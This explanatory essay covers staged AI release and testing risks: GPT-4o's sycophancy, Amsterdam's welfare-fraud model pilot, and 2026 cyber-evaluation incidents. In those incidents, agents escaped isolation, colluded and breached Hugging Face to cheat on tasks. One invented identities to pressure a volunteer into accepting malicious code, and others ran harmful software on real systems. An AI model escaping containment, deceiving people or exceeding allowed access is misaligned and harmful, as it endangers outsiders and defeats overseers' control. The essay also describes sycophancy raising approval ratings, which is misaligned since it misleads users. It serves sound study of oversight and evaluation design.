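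A bigger live test would probably not have helped. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then judged it by the same kind of ratings. People tend to approve of replies that agree with them, so the fault could look like an improvement in the test, and adding users would only have measured that misleading approval more precisely. OpenAI also relied too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, according to its own statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

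OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour such as deception or a bad personality as a reason to block a release, even when the live test looks good. It is adding tests for sycophancy, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and planning an early phase for some releases in which volunteers give feedback. These changes address the failure, which was in what OpenAI measured. The testers' instincts were right this time, but it is hard to say how far to trust them because OpenAI does not report how often testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine.

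### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

In Amsterdam, the problem was uneven harm. When someone there applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. The city built a model called Smart Check to take over that decision from caseworkers, hoping to investigate fewer people, find more real errors and treat groups more equally than they did.

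*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes how the city tested its model. The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate those the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of all those with it. The city used this rate as its main measure of fairness.

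The city then reweighted its training data so that past cases in which people with non-Western nationalities had made errors had less influence. On the same test applications, most of the gap between nationalities disappeared. In its entry in the algorithm register on Overheid.nl, a Dutch government website, the city told the public that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

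In the 2023 live pilot, the bias returned in the opposite direction. Some of the figures below for men and women come from the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a report by journalists from several outlets.

| Who decided | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the pilot | Dutch | Women |
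| First model, on past applications | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, on past applications | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, a small sample for measuring gaps of this size. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a relative gap of 22%. The 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.3 to +7 percentage points, so chance alone could explain the difference. To detect such a gap reliably, the city would need about 2,000 applicants of each sex, and far more to study a smaller group such as migrant women.

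Accounts of the pilot differ. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was barely better at finding real errors. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. An inconclusive result is reasonable to expect from 1,600 applications, but it was not good enough for a city that had promised to prevent discrimination.

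In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project. The city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate, and he later said he would have found a biased pilot very hard to justify. Project manager Paul de Koning had wanted about 12 more months of testing, according to Pulitzer Center. At the pilot's pace, that would have added several thousand applications, perhaps enough to show whether the difference between men and women was real. It would also have put more people through investigations prompted by a model that might be unfair.

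Staged release partly worked here, because the city found a serious warning sign before adopting the model permanently. But the city then went back to relying on caseworkers whose decisions, according to its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals.

Which group the first model treated worse also depended on the measure. Among the applicants it flagged, 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch were flagged wrongly, so by that measure it was harder on Dutch applicants. But among all applicants, those who were not Dutch were more likely to face a needless investigation. Lighthouse Reports explains that when groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, making a model fairer by one such measure makes it less fair by another. Someone therefore has to decide which inequality matters before a pilot can reveal uneven harm.

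### Looking for warnings instead of harm

Supporters of small releases reply that an organisation can watch for an early warning of the harm, an event that tends to precede it and is more common. Suppose that 5% of the hospital's patients need an unplanned transfer to intensive care, and that the candidate raises both transfers and missed deteriorations by a tenth. The hospital could detect the rise in transfers with about 32,000 patients under each policy instead of 334,000. The test would take six months rather than five and a half years, and would cause about 16 extra missed deteriorations rather than 167.

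Near misses and minor contacts can serve the same purpose. Waymo already uses near misses to forecast collisions, and minor contacts are far more common than serious crashes. Infobae reports that Waymo's cars had 797 crashes in six months under a federal rule that counts any physical contact. They seem to have had only about three serious crashes in their whole driverless history.

But minor events are a good warning of serious ones only if the two rise and fall together. The IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of all kinds but 81% fewer with injuries, according to Clubic, so a count of all crashes would have understated the benefit. In Austin the cars had 4% more crashes than human drivers, but in Waymo's own figures their injury crashes there were 79% below the human rate. Waymo's figures include later miles and many more of them, so the comparison is rough, but anyone who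 judged the Austin service by its total crashes might have stopped it by mistake.

A warning measure is most likely to mislead when the policy affects the measure other than by changing the harm itself. Suppose nurses report 40 of every 100 near misses. The hospital's candidate policy cuts near misses from 100 to 80 a month, but its alerts also remind nurses to report them, so they now report 60%. Reports rise from 40 to 48, which makes the ward look more dangerous even though it is safer. With GPT-4o, the measure was misleading in the other direction, because flattery raised users' approval without serving them better. Before relying on a warning measure, an organisation can check whether the measure rose and fell with the actual harm under earlier policies. It should be especially wary of any measure that it also used to train the model.

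The usual way to detect uneven harm is to oversample the group at risk. In the earlier example, the candidate doubled missed deteriorations from 0.5% to 1% among the 1,000 monthly patients who speak little of the staff's language. At the 5% stage, only 50 of these patients would get the candidate each month, and the hospital would need about 50 months to detect the doubling. If it gave them half of the stage's 500 places, it would need about 13 months. The group would then bear half of the risk while making up a tenth of the patients, which is hard to defend unless its members agree. The hospital can get some of the benefit without exposing more of them to the candidate by following up these patients more closely, with interpreters and a review of every case, because staff may be missing harm to people who find it hard to complain.

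Detecting slow harm depends more on how long the organisation follows users than on how many it follows. If a harm takes six months on average to appear, with the same chance of appearing in each month, only about 15% of the eventual cases show up in the first month, whether the release reaches a thousand people or a million. To see the rest, the organisation has to keep following the first users and keep a comparison group on the incumbent for just as long. This is hard to carry out because, if the candidate looks better after a month, the organisation will be under pressure to give it to everyone, and the comparison group will disappear before the slow harm appears.

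## Whether tests can harm people outside them

A staged release exposes a few people to a new policy to protect many more, whereas a test before release is supposed to expose nobody. Tests of software that only computes come close to this. A driving policy that crashes in a simulator injures no one. If the invented hospital runs its candidate on last year's records, it gets a list of scores, and no patient's care changes unless somebody acts on them.

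If an agent's command to send an email or change a file reaches a real server, it has the same effect in a test as in ordinary use. The safety of the test therefore depends on what separates the agent from other people's computers. In 2026, that separation failed or was missing in tests by three organisations.

### Three tests that reached outsiders

All three tests measured how well language models can attack computer systems, which developers need to know before deciding what safeguards a model requires. The agent has to find information hidden in a practice network. Testers usually switch off some of the model's safeguards to measure everything it can do.

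OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a very difficult test of this kind, run in July mainly on a research model it did not plan to release. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, although they could use an internal service to install software. They got onto the internet anyway, worked together and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the attack to the police without knowing who was behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* reports that OpenAI has since reviewed its models' activity more widely and told over 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its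 agents.

A team at OpenAI had seen an agent reach the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant. OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, were not running on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, investigated independently, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the warnings in May.

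OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test computers, set up with the testing firm Irregular, were online because the two companies had misunderstood each other. In the most serious case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. In another, a model put harmful software online, and it ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incident dated from April. By the end of July, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

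Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It has promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on outside testing firms. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) adds that the company paused some training.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately left internet access on. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it wanted the agents to have what a capable human attacker would have. The institute was comparing two practice networks in 122 runs with seven models. It had separated the agents from its own systems, which protected those systems but not anyone else. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. One agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code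 into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

AISI found no resulting harm, but it says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding network controls and live monitoring. Similar incidents have affected Google, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026).

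The rates in these reports are hard to compare. Anthropic found trouble in about one run in 23,500 and AISI in one in 12, but AISI's agents had open internet access and harder tasks. AISI's runs were also not independent, since some agents found and reused what earlier ones had left online. One wrong setting can give thousands of runs outside access at once, so if someone has changed the setup, a long record without trouble is weak evidence that the next test will be safe.

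### Why a test can be riskier than the product

A model under test often lacks the protections of the version customers use. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise the computers around it during the same kind of test. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and supporting software. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its test models did. Testers have a good reason to remove these protections, but outsiders then depend almost entirely on the test's isolation to keep them safe.

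Very hard tasks add to the danger. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks in its test, yet these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents with no legitimate way to succeed kept trying other ways. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions made a task look impossible within the rules. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed.

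A third problem is that developers try to make tests hard to recognise, and a model that can't tell practice networks from real ones may mistake a real network for a test. One of Anthropic's models noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded from weak evidence that it was still in a simulation and went ahead. An older model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while a newer one stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic warns against reading a trend into these three uncontrolled cases.

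### Realism against isolation

A tester who wants to know what an agent will do on the internet has a reason to connect it. The table compares ways to avoid a full connection.

| Separation | What the tester can learn | What the tester misses | Remaining risk to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full isolation | Skill at tasks that fit inside the test computers | Anything that depends on outside services or people | Low if the isolation holds |
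| Simulated services | How the agent would treat other people and systems, including whether it would harm them | Responses that the simulation gets wrong | Low if the isolation holds |
| Read-only access | How well the agent finds and uses current information | What it would do if it could post, buy or change things | Some, because each request also sends information out |

Simulated services are well suited to studying the question that AISI's test raised by accident. A tester can give the agent a simulated volunteer and count how often it lies to him, which is impossible in full isolation and shouldn't be done in a live test. But if the simulated volunteer gives in more easily than real people do, the agent's deception will look more effective than it is, and if he behaves oddly, the agent may recognise the test.

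An agent with read-only access can still send private information to outside sites. If an agent working on someone's medical question searches for their name and symptoms, the search site receives both. Access to live pages can also make a test less valid, because the agent may find published answers. OpenAI's agents went to outside systems largely to cheat, so isolation would have made that test more valid as well as safer.

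OpenAI now trains its most advanced models in what it calls an offline world, a stored copy of part of the web in which agents can browse, search and use applications. According to ETV Bharat, OpenAI believes that neither training nor most testing needs the live internet. But a stored copy goes out of date, and it can't show how a website's owner or other users would react.

On 20 September a model got out of its offline test environment through a faulty network setting, and OpenAI paused its most advanced training until 1 October. It had teams of its strongest models search for further weaknesses. They found ways out of individual test machines and ways for supposedly separate agents to communicate, but no route to the internet that they could easily use without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI used these findings to strengthen its systems. METR and Redwood Research also found new weaknesses,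 according to UA.News.

Isolation also takes money and time. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a Greek news report, cites an OpenAI security engineer as saying that training draws on many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers keep changing the test environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that cutting data centres off completely would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone.

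Defenders of live testing can also argue that customers will connect the agent to the internet anyway, so an isolated test only postpones the first contact. This is a fair argument for testing the finished product online with its safeguards on, narrow permissions and someone watching, but not for connecting a model whose safeguards the testers have removed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar order, in which the company relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows least about how a model behaves, and more on the model's own conduct as it gives the model wider access.

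Monitoring can limit the damage when isolation fails, but only if people react quickly. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false before they are expected to pause the work. The harmful software in Anthropic's test was online for about an hour, so a response that used all the time allowed could have come too late for most of the 15 systems. The monitoring also needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

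### People whose records feed a test

Even a perfectly isolated test can affect people whose conversations or medical records it uses. They may not know about the test, and they are the ones harmed if an employee reads something private or the records leak. If an agent has any outside connection while replaying a real conversation, it may also send the user's details to a stranger.

Organisations usually reduce this risk by removing identifiers. They delete names, telephone numbers and record numbers, and make other details less exact. Suppose a town has 50,000 people whose birthdays are spread evenly over 80 years. There are about 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex, so the chance that nobody else in town shares a given person's combination is

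(1 − 1/58,400)⁴⁹,⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 42%

Anyone who knows the birth dates of people in the town could identify two fifths of those people in records without names. If the records give only the year of birth, about 310 people share each combination, but someone who also knows the date of a person's hospital visit may still find that person's record.

Conversations are harder to make anonymous because people identify themselves through what they describe. If the only midwife on a small island mentions her work in a message about her divorce, people could recognize her without seeing her name. Removing more details can ruin the test. In the earlier example of a 14-year-old who asks about painkillers, the user's age is what makes an adult dose dangerous. If software deleted all ages, the question would no longer test safety. Replacing 14 with 13 would keep the danger, but testers have to know which details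 matter.

In a silent trial, the hospital must also link each prediction to what later happened to the same patient. It can replace names with codes and store the key separately, but anyone with the key can still identify every patient.

Another protection is to let people opt out, which makes the forecast less representative. If a share s of users opt out, the true rate of a misbehaviour is

(1 − s) × r₁ + s × r₂

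where r₁ is the rate among those who stay in and r₂ the rate among those who leave. Suppose 20% opt out, and a model gives harmful replies in 10 of every 100,000 messages from the others but in 30 of every 100,000 from them, because they discuss more sensitive subjects. The true rate is 14, while the forecast is 10. Replaying more conversations from the same users would not correct it. If the developer also leaves out the same people when it counts misbehaviour after release, it will find a rate of 10 and believe that its forecast was right.

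The developer can at least publish the share who opted out and show how the forecast would change if r₂ were, say, five times r₁, which would make the rate 18. Using only volunteers' conversations avoids the privacy problem more fully, but the forecasts may be worse, as they were when Williams and colleagues used WildChat. The age of WildChat's conversations probably explains part of that gap.

### Safety cases and pauses

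In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any developer continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally these would be full safety cases, like those in the UN driving rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested using safety cases for decisions to develop a model as well as to deploy it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each safety case to a particular context, so evidence about one test environment does not automatically cover another.

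*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article by 卜, describes OpenAI's plan. Someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time, and the company tells affected outsiders as soon as possible after a serious incident.

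A safety case would probably have helped in two of the three incidents. Anthropic's test rested on the claim that the models had no internet access, and anyone asked for evidence could have checked the connection. AISI would have had to defend its decision to leave access open. OpenAI's case is less clear, because the company had tested its isolation and the agents used weaknesses that nobody knew about. A safety case could still have required the company to monitor the tests in case the isolation failed.

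OpenAI accepts that it can't yet make these arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment. OpenAI's November account adds a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI commentator thezvi doubted whether the plan would be enough but thought it would be far better than existing practice if fully carried out. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

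The proposals had widened by the start of December. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and want each company to prove that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass a set level. They did not settle who would enforce this. OpenAI would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. Anthropic has meanwhile delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, in addition to its 14-day wait before internal use for AI research, and says the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.
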